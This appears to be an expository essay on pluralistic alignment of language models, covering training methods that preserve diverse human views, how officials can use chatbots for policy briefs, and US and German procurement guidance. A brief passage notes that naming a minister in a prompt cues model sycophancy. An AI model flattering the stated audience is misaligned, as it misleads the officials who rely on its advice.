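Raters who like short, decisive answers would reward a model for leaving positions out. A developer who rewarded coverage alone might get answers that mix invented positions with real ones. For testing, Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the positions in an answer that people actually support. If people hold five positions on a traffic question, and an answer lists three of them plus one that nobody holds, its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. A training reward would need both measures, along with the same minimum standard for a fair description that a coverage test needs.

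Direct evidence on this kind of training is scarce, perhaps because people first have to supply the list of positions. Zhang and colleagues' tests with varied candidate answers are fairly similar. They tried four ways of learning from those answers, ranging from putting ten examples in the prompt to DPO, but each aimed to make a model favour one neglected position. A developer would still have to teach the model to present that position beside the others.

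### Several community models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) leaves the main model alone and gives it advisers. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral and made six versions of it, training each on news or social media from the American left, centre or right. The main model then uses these community models in one of three ways:

- For Overton pluralism, every community model comments on the question and the main model combines the comments into one answer.
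- For steerable pluralism, the main model picks the comment that best fits the requested value or group and writes its answer from that.
- For distributional pluralism, the main model answers once after reading each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

The researchers tested six main models from 2023 and 2024. These are the results for ChatGPT:

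| Test | Best alternative | With community models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant values that the answer reflects | about 19% | 29% |
| Choosing the most common survey answer of a given American group | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Distance from national survey answers (0 is a perfect match) | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The relative gain in coverage is large, but the answers still missed most of the values on the researchers' list. Adding community models for the cultures of different continents raised coverage to 38 per cent. On the last test, a version of ChatGPT without preference training did even better with the same advisers, at 0.274.

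The main model's answers also leave out much of the community models' advice. On average, only 51 per cent of the comments appeared in the final answer, and about a third of the answer's sentences came from none of them. A city could train a community model on the minutes of its traders' association and still find the traders' views missing from half of its briefs.

The main attraction is that adding a community later is fairly easy. Adding a model trained on texts about African cultures brought the system's answers 6.7 per cent closer to surveys in Nigeria and Kenya without affecting the match elsewhere. But the result depends on how the perspectives are divided. Wu and Bodhwani note that if every component has equal weight, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody's views have changed.

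### Reward models for a mixed public

A developer can also keep one language model and make the reward model recognise that raters differ. Pooled comparisons hide this, as the city with a 60 per cent and a 40 per cent group showed. A mixture model instead assumes several groups, each with its own scores, and treats a comparison between answers *a* and *b* as coming from one of them:

P(a preferred to b) = sum over groups of (group's share × P(a preferred to b in that group))

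Training estimates the shares and the scores together, and nobody needs to tell the model which group a rater belongs to. Suppose that people choose the option they like better 90 per cent of the time. Before seeing any choices, the model gives a new rater a 40 per cent chance of belonging to the group that opposes a charge. If the rater prefers no charge to charging, that becomes

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

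After a second choice of the same kind, it is 0.98. The reward model can then predict how this rater will judge the next answer.

Training a model to keep several positions requires several choices from each person. If every resident makes only one comparison between charging and not charging, two firmly opposed groups can produce the same totals as one undecided public. The Community Alignment dataset is more suitable because its participants made an average of about 65 comparisons each.

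Wu and Bodhwani list several methods that build such differences into the reward model, including PAL and GDPO. They warn that an inferred group may predict choices well without corresponding to any community or shared value. A developer should check that the same groups appear in a new sample of people and that they predict answers to new questions better than simple descriptions do. Even then, the developer knows only who prefers what, and still needs a rule for whose preferences the language model should follow.

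Maximin training uses one such rule. In its basic form, the developer estimates each group's average reward, adjusts the model to raise the lowest one, and repeats. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version called MaxMin-RLHF in 2024.

Training a model to protect the worst-off group doesn't necessarily make it offer several positions. In the city where public transport gives everyone a satisfaction of 0.7, a model with the best maximin policy recommends it every time, which is as narrow as always recommending charging. If public transport gives everyone only 0.3, the best policy is to recommend charging half the time and no charge the other half. Each group then averages 0.5, but an official who asks once sees only one side's favourite and not the compromise of public transport.

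### Training on whole distributions

For distributional pluralism, a developer can replace the reward with a record of how often people give each answer. The usual training measure is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ (share of people who give the answer × log of the model's probability for it)

Whether a model keeps giving the minority answer depends on the training objective. Suppose that 70 per cent of residents oppose a charge and 30 per cent support it. A model that assigns those probabilities to the two answers has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible, while one that assigns 99 per cent to "oppose" has a loss of 1.39. If training instead rewarded the model for matching a randomly chosen resident, always answering "oppose" would match 70 per cent of the time, while answering in a 70–30 split would match only 58 per cent of the time.

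Spectrum Tuning trains a model on more than 90 tasks, including surveys, ratings by individual people, poems in a given form and random draws from a list of numbers. Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several answers from the same source in random order. The model learns only from predicting the answers. It predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers. It can use earlier answers to predict later ones, so it learns to adjust to a particular person or group. One in five examples omits the description, so the model has to rely on the answers alone.

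Sorensen and colleagues started from the pretrained versions of their three models and tested the results on data from sources outside the training set. For the international survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA, these are the divergences from people's answers, where lower is better:

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
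| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

(The distances in the *Modular Pluralism* results are the square root of this measure.) Over seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning did better than pretraining alone in 10 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. Instruction tuning did worse than pretraining alone in 20 of the 21. Spectrum Tuning therefore helps mostly by avoiding the damage from instruction tuning while still teaching the model to give valid answers, which pretrained models often fail to do.

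Variety improved much more. On the 22 tasks with many valid answers, Gemma produced 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts without examples, compared with 6.2 for the better of its two other versions. The figures were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama.

When people judged Gemma's answers to ordinary chat requests, the advantage was less consistent. On one set of 100 requests, Spectrum Tuning produced a larger number of distinct, usable answers than either alternative. On another set it did no better than the pretrained model, partly because the tuned model often failed to follow instructions such as "in five words". Spectrum-tuned models also do worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability. An official who needs a one-page brief on a deadline would probably find such a model frustrating.

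In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) objects that *Modular Pluralism* assumes each community model represents its community well. Jo instead used a more direct method, training a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters on the percentage of people who gave each answer to American opinion questions. On questions outside the training set, the model's average distance from people's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model.

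Much of that gain may come from the model learning to be less certain. Flattening all of the original model's probabilities by the same amount, with no other training, reduced the distance to 0.17, which is more than half of the improvement. Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and found that this improved its answers on nearly every other topic. The clearest case was training on politics and COVID, which improved answers about trust in institutions. This could be because opinions on different topics are related, but a general tendency to give more even answers would also help on every topic. Comparing each result with a flattened version of the original model would help separate these two explanations.

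The side effects were hard to predict. Training on the opinion questions made the model worse at multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people respond to prompts such as "name something people read", made it better at the same tests. But the model trained on *Family Feud* cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. A city that trained an assistant on a survey of its residents would have to retest the assistant's ordinary writing as well as check its percentages.

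Survey data are expensive, and *Sample What You Say* describes a cheaper approach, which is to train a model to sample from the distribution it states. In survey tests by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, the percentages that models stated were closer to people's answers than the models' own choices were, so this training could bring a model's choices closer to people's answers. It would also teach the model to reproduce any mistakes in the percentages it states.

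### Safety and whose ratings count

Safety training relies on people to say which answers are harmful, and they often disagree. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to requests about gender. The raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers. Men rated the same answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did.

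The researchers then trained seven open models on different parts and versions of these data, and had GPT-4o-mini score their answers. Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by 0.035. Answers showed more emotional awareness when models were trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' (by 0.049), and on white participants' ratings rather than Black participants' (by 0.046). These differences were small but consistent across the models.

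Technical choices mattered more. The table gives the reduction in toxicity compared with no training:

| What the developer varied | Version | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | 0.242 |
| | Three points | 0.225 |
| | Two points, without neutral ratings | 0.198 |
| Disagreement between raters | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| | Majority vote | 0.158 |
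| | One rater at random | 0.146 |
| | Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, since keeping every rating worked 53 per cent better than a majority vote. But averaging, which also combines the ratings into a single number, did almost as well as keeping them separate. The benefit may therefore come mostly from recording how strongly people objected, which a majority vote discards. Requiring full agreement probably did poorly partly because only about 15 per cent of the answers qualified, which left little data.

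The choice of optimiser made the largest difference. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to a request and rewards each one based on how it compares with the others. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. DPO also raised emotional awareness by 0.084, against 0.029 for GRPO. This is a good reason to try DPO first on ratings like these, but it doesn't show that DPO is better in general, because the two methods need differently prepared data.

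DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when that was its only goal, and by about a third less when the model was also trained for emotional awareness. Adding the second goal did not clearly improve emotional awareness, because training against toxicity alone raised it by 0.068, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.084 increase from training on both goals.

The researchers write that inclusive approaches improve safety rather than reducing it, but their study supports less than they claim. A single model evaluated the trained models, so it is unclear whether the women, conservatives or Black participants who supplied the ratings would have preferred the results. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time, so their tests can't show whether any of the models kept more than one position.

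Safety sometimes requires a narrow answer. *Modular Pluralism* tests models on moral dilemmas, where they should be divided, and on clear cases, where they should be certain. Aligned models were too certain about the dilemmas, and unaligned models were too unsure about the clear cases. Adding the community models reduced both problems, and the overall error was 16 per cent lower than with the best alternative.

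The openness that makes these methods useful also creates risks. Anyone can add a community model, including one trained on hateful posts, as *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges. Spectrum Tuning starts from pretrained models, which lack the safety training of commercial assistants. Many companies don't let outsiders use their pretrained models. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether a company can offer a model that is highly steerable and matches the distribution of human responses while keeping its safety limits.

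### Small models and deployed ones

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones officials use:

| Method | Models in the tests |
|---|---|
| Comparing values of β with replay | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Training on survey percentages (Jo) | 1 billion |
| Varying raters, scales and optimisers (Ali and colleagues) | 1 to 14 billion |
| Spectrum Tuning | 8 to 14 billion |
| *Modular Pluralism* | Main models of 7 to 70 billion, and ChatGPT; community models of 7 billion |

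Larger models may lose less when they learn a new distribution, or their stronger habits may be harder to change, but these tests can't show which.

No developer appears to have said that a deployed assistant uses any of these methods, but companies disclose little about how they train their models, so one may be using them without saying so. OpenAI's public consultation changed the rules its models should follow but not how training treats disagreement, and Meta's researchers trained only test versions.

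A ministry that buys access to a commercial model usually can't change the model's parameters or reward model. It could still try the community approach, because the Overton and steerable versions need only the commercial model's text output. The ministry would have to train a small model on what local traders have written, pass the small model's comments to the commercial model with each request, and check whether the final brief still mentions the shops.

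## Running a brainstorm with the models that exist

Most offices won't train even a small community model. An official can still choose what she does before opening the chatbot, what she asks it and whom she talks to afterwards, and her office can choose which models to buy. Researchers have tested some of these measures in experiments, though seldom on policy questions, while others are only practical advice.

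### Before asking

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested something very close to Mor Naaman's habit of writing down his thoughts before asking an AI for help. They asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim, such as that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own. Those who wrote first submitted more ideas, and their ideas were 0.75 standard deviations less similar to the model's. The variety within each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

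Part of this result follows from the design, because the second group had at least three ideas on the page before the model could influence them. That is also a good reason to copy the method. If the official has already written "access for shops", a chatbot's list can't stop her from thinking of it. But the study measured similarity by overlapping words, so some of the difference may be in wording rather than ideas.

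*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compares ways of dividing the work between people and a model. In its second experiment, people who led the process and received suggestions from the model had more varied ideas than people who started from a single model-written answer (by 1.04 standard deviations) or who went back and forth with the model in the lead (by 0.79). The first experiment did not show this advantage, so its size is uncertain. Another human-led mode, based on questions, beat the single answer in both experiments but did no better than going back and forth. Starting to write from a single answer seems to be the worst of these options.

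For the traffic brief, the official's own list should include the people affected as well as the policies. Writing the list takes a few minutes, and her manager can later compare it with the final brief. Anything in the brief that isn't on the list came from the chatbot or from later research.

A ministry's IT department could also test its assistant and tell staff, for example, that the assistant usually puts efficiency first. General warnings about bias failed in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, but *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI for writing when researchers described values it might have. However, an official who trusts the assistant less may still not think of the shops.

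### Asking for several answers

A user who asks a model for the "best approach" usually gets its most typical answer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking for five answers with a probability for each. According to the paper, preference training narrows a model's replies to each kind of request, so the typical reply to a request for one joke is an overused joke. When the request is for several jokes with probabilities, the typical reply is itself a fairly realistic spread of jokes. To get less common answers, the user can also ask only for those with a probability below 0.10.

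Across poems, stories and jokes, this method made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
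| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that a plain request to list all possible answers did about as well as Verbalized Sampling. They tested 18 open models, giving each distinct answer a quality score and dividing the total by the highest score that 50 answers could reach. On requests from real chatbot users, the best model scored 18.5 per cent when asked for one answer at a time and 23.8 per cent when asked for a full list. Answers later in the list were of lower quality, so the official should read them more critically but not skip them, because an unusual position may appear there.

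When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name American states, the probabilities it stated, averaged over ten attempts, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. A figure of 0.05 beside "protect access for local shops" may therefore reflect how common the idea is in writing. It is not the share of residents who agree or the chance that the policy will work, so the official should delete it before sending the brief to anyone who might read it that way.

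None of the tasks in *Verbalized Sampling* was a policy brief, and five different answers could still all be ways of charging drivers. The official should therefore ask for the kind of variety she needs: "Suggest five approaches to congestion, each based on a different view of what the city should protect." The closest test of such a prompt is in Meta's work on the Community Alignment dataset, where asking for diverse values made traditional answers much more common.

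An early item can also set the pattern for the rest of a list. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of fitness products, where a first idea for a progress-tracking device may lead to more such devices. A list that opens with a cordon charge could likewise continue with more charges. The paper describes a remedy in which the model writes short titles, revises them until they all differ, and only then develops each idea. This suits a busy official, who can look over ten titles in a minute and ask for replacements before the model writes any persuasive paragraphs.

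Sorting the titles into groups, as Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest, makes gaps easier to see. Their ETHOS article also warns that a model trained mostly on text from elsewhere may miss local possibilities. Both points are advice, but they take little effort to follow.

Decision-makers can also vary the language of the request. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model reason in several languages broadens the range of cultural knowledge and values in its answers. A ministry with bilingual staff could easily try this, although answers that cover more of the world's values won't necessarily cover more of the values held in a particular city.

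### Asking for other positions and for objections

The official can next go through her list of stakeholders and ask the model what each would want. Helming and Marsh recommend this in their June 2026 guidelines for AlgorithmWatch, though they illustrate it with an invented scene rather than experimental results. The advice makes sense because a series of requests brings out several sets of priorities.

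*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that giving a model a persona can narrow its ideas, much as a fixed way of seeing a problem narrows a person's. An assistant playing a shopkeeper might write about parking in every answer. The persona may also be a caricature, like the simulated respondents in Verasight's test, so it is safer to ask the model to argue for a value, such as access to small shops, than to play someone who holds it.

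Helming and Marsh also suggest asking for critiques of the shortlist. In their scene, the officials notice that all their prompts have asked for arguments in favour, so they ask for objections from small business owners and from commuters. They then change the shortlist or write down why the objections don't change it.

Asking for objections is worth doing, but a chatbot can produce one to almost any policy, so the official learns very little from merely getting one. She should look for a claim that would change the recommendation if true, and check it. She should also request objections to every option in the same words, preferably in a new conversation for each. Otherwise a charge might look worse than a bus lane only because she asked harder questions about it. Even then, a critique usually stays close to the proposal. A trader's objection to a charge may lead her to exempt deliveries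 without making her consider whether the city should charge at all.

### Using models from different developers

A second chatbot might have ideas that the first one lacks. The results from Liu and colleagues, on the same quality-and-variety score, are only partly encouraging:

| Where the 50 answers come from | Requests from real users | Hand-picked requests |
|---|---|---|
| The best model overall | 23.8% | 47.0% |
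| The two best models overall, 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| The best model for each request, chosen with hindsight | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Different models are good at different requests, but an official can't know in advance which one will be good at hers. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict the best model for each request, but on new requests from real users it raised the score only from 23.8 to 26.3 per cent. Pairing the two best models raised the score little or not at all.

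This comparison only partly tests the use of models from two developers. For the requests from real users, the two best models came from the same family, OLMo. The pair for the hand-picked requests, Qwen and Llama, came from different developers and scored slightly lower than the best model alone. The comparison also kept the total at 50 answers, but an official who reads a second list in addition to the first sees more ideas.

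So a second model is a reasonable way to look for more ideas but a poor way to confirm the first model's ideas. If both chatbots recommend a congestion charge, their agreement may be little more evidence than one answer, as with the five offices that shared a model.

### The traffic brief under AlgorithmWatch's guidelines

An official could do all this and still leave her minister unable to tell what came from the chatbot. Helming and Marsh's guidelines address this with three principles. Staff should treat every answer as a first draft containing choices they didn't make, and they must show how they challenged or accepted those choices. The organisation should learn by recording its experience and discussing it as a group.

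The guidelines turn these principles into seven steps. In the scene that accompanies them, an official called Alex drafts the traffic brief and a manager called Morgan approves it:

| Step | What happens with the traffic brief |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the use is in scope | It is, because the chatbot could affect the goal, the options or whose interests count; copying figures into a table would normally be out of scope |
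| 2. Name an owner and a checker | Alex answers for the chatbot's influence on the brief, and Morgan checks it |
| 3. Make sure both know the risks | Morgan warns that the chatbot's "key issues" could set the direction for all later research |
| 4. Challenge and expand the answers | Alex lists stakeholders from existing files, asks the general question, then repeats it for each stakeholder's interests |
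| 5. Keep a short record | A table shows the solutions and sources for each interest, and the team marks whatever it added after using the chatbot |
| 6. Check the record | Morgan finds that the chatbot may have played too strong a part in the first shortlist |
| 7. Review the process as a team | The team samples six briefs and adds a list of stakeholders to its guidance |

In the last step, the team notices that most answers open with congestion pricing and that retailers and disability groups appear only when someone asks about them. The example is fictional, so these findings aren't evidence about real chatbots. They illustrate patterns that a team could find through regular review but would miss by checking one brief.

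Naming an owner prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else considered the trade-offs. The record can be short, but it should show what the chatbot contributed, what the owner accepted or doubted, and which other framings of the problem the owner considered. If Morgan can't find any sign that Alex looked at alternatives, Morgan sends the brief back.

In the scene, Alex also wants a panel of experts to criticise the chatbot-assisted shortlist. Morgan sensibly prefers to ask the experts for their own proposals first, to avoid steering the discussion. The reasoning is the same as for writing one's own list first, and the same order would work for a meeting with the traders' association. Doshi-Velez and Glassman likewise conclude that diverse teams and stakeholders may have to check whose voices are missing, because software can't always recognise them in a text.

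For the risks in step 3, Helming and Marsh recommend swap tests, in which the official changes only the stated audience or the named source, as in the tests of real models described earlier. A single swap proves very little, though. Suppose that an assistant says the evidence favours a charge in 70 per cent of its answers, whoever is asking. The chance that two answers disagree is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

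An official who ran the test once would have a 42 per cent chance of seeing an apparent reversal, even though the audience made no difference. If she ran each version ten times, a gap of five or more answers would appear by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. She won't do that for every brief, so it makes more sense for the ministry to run repeated swap tests centrally and tell staff the results.

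It is also unclear how well the whole process works. AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork. A ministry could test this by having a random half of its teams use the process for a few months, then asking outsiders to count the positions in every team's briefs.

### What other official guidance asks for

Government guidance usually calls for human oversight too. The UK AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to review and validate AI outputs. AlgorithmWatch objects that this assumes the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed.

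The German federal guidelines call for traceable results and human oversight, but let each authority decide which steps can use AI while keeping the results traceable. They also suggest trying several prompts for the same task. The Swiss government's AI competence centre goes further on accountability, saying that officials must always be able to justify decisions based on a chatbot's output.

This comparison comes from an organisation that promotes its own guidelines, so a ministry should read the originals before choosing among them. Still, the criticism is fair on the main point. "Review the output" is a clear instruction for checking a figure of 15–25 per cent, but someone reviewing a value judgement also needs to know what to look for. For example, a reviewer who has a list of the city's five positions can see that two are missing from the output.

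Some official guidance may add to the problem. AlgorithmWatch found advice to put context in the prompt, such as that a text is for a particular minister. This can make the answer more relevant, but it also gives the model a cue for sycophancy, so officials should name the minister only when asking about tone and length.

### The cost in time

Officials often use chatbots because they are short of time, and every step described here takes time. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who wrote their own ideas first spent an average of 711 seconds on the task, compared with 575 for the others. The first step alone added about two and a quarter minutes, or 24 per cent.

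The full process takes much longer. Suppose the official spends 15 minutes on her own list, 45 on extra prompts and objections, and 15 on the record, and her manager spends 20 minutes checking it, for a total of 95 minutes. If the chatbot saves three hours on the brief, the office still saves 85 minutes overall, but if it saves only one hour, the office loses 35 minutes. The second case may be common, since most civil servants in the British staff survey did not report saving even an hour a week with AI.

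AlgorithmWatch replies that safeguards and the friction they bring are essential to democracy. This is a good answer for a decision about who pays to enter the city centre, but a weaker one for the wording of a meeting invitation. The guidelines allow for this difference, because step 1 excludes uses that can't affect a decision, and officials don't have to repeat the whole process for every prompt. Time saved is also the wrong measure if the official used the chatbot to find better options rather than to finish a brief faster.

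An official with twenty minutes would probably do best to write her own list, ask the model for several positions in one request, and phone someone whose interests are missing from both lists. Experiments give some support to the first two steps. The phone call is common sense, and only it could bring in something neither she nor the model knew.

### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

A careful official still depends on the model her office has bought, and the United States government has made neutrality a condition of purchase. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies how to apply it on 11 December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the order's two principles:

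- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies must write these principles into new contracts for language models, except those for national security systems, where the memo only encourages it. Suppliers show compliance mainly through documents. Agencies must request at least the supplier's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often covering training, known risks and test scores), user guidance, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

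An agency that wants more assurance may ask about the system's standing instructions, any changes a reseller has made, and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Where possible, it should avoid demanding the model's parameters. The contract must let the agency terminate it if the supplier refuses to correct a violation.

Agencies can choose to request the results of bias tests under the OMB memo, but its minimum requirements don't include them, and it sets no score that a model has to reach. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates that minimum by reporting that the memo directs suppliers to measure and disclose political bias.

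The rules have applied to new purchases since the memo's date, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

Vought defends the policy by arguing that the public can trust government AI more if its answers are reliable and free from ideological bias. The disclosure rules partly support this argument. An official can't see that a reseller has told her assistant to stress value for money, but her department can make the reseller disclose this before the department signs a contract. The exception for judgements that users request is also useful, because it allows steerable models that argue for the shops and then for clean air.

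Hickok (2026) criticises the memo in Lawfare for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo's text supports both criticisms. The bias tests it mentions are the supplier's own, and the phrase "to the extent practicable" gives agencies an easy reason to leave old contracts unchanged. An agency could repeat the tests itself, and the memo says it may request evaluation tools, but the agency doesn't have to use them.

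The order's definition of neutrality is a deeper problem. It bans only intentional built-in judgements, but many of a model's leanings are side effects of its training data. An assistant might therefore comply even if it opens every traffic brief with a congestion charge or never mentions local shops, since neither habit is obviously partisan. The order's title also names bias from one political direction, although its principles apply to any. Without an agreed test of neutrality, a supplier may decide it is safest to avoid whatever the current administration would call ideological.

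The American memo focuses on what the supplier built into the model. Germany's federal guidelines, as AlgorithmWatch describes them, put more of the burden on the authorities that use AI, which should be able to trace and oversee the result. Both governments also worry about foreign influence. An American agency may ask whether any training took place abroad or whether the supplier changed the model to satisfy another country's rules, and the German guidelines include the goal of "digital sovereignty", meaning not relying on American companies.

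Either approach can fail without the other. An American department could buy a compliant model and accept its first answer every time. Excellent records would not stop a German department from using a slanted assistant. A transport ministry would do better to combine the two approaches. It could require the supplier to disclose standing instructions and announce model updates, and test the assistant on its own traffic requests before signing. It could then expect the official who uses the assistant to show where the list of options came from.
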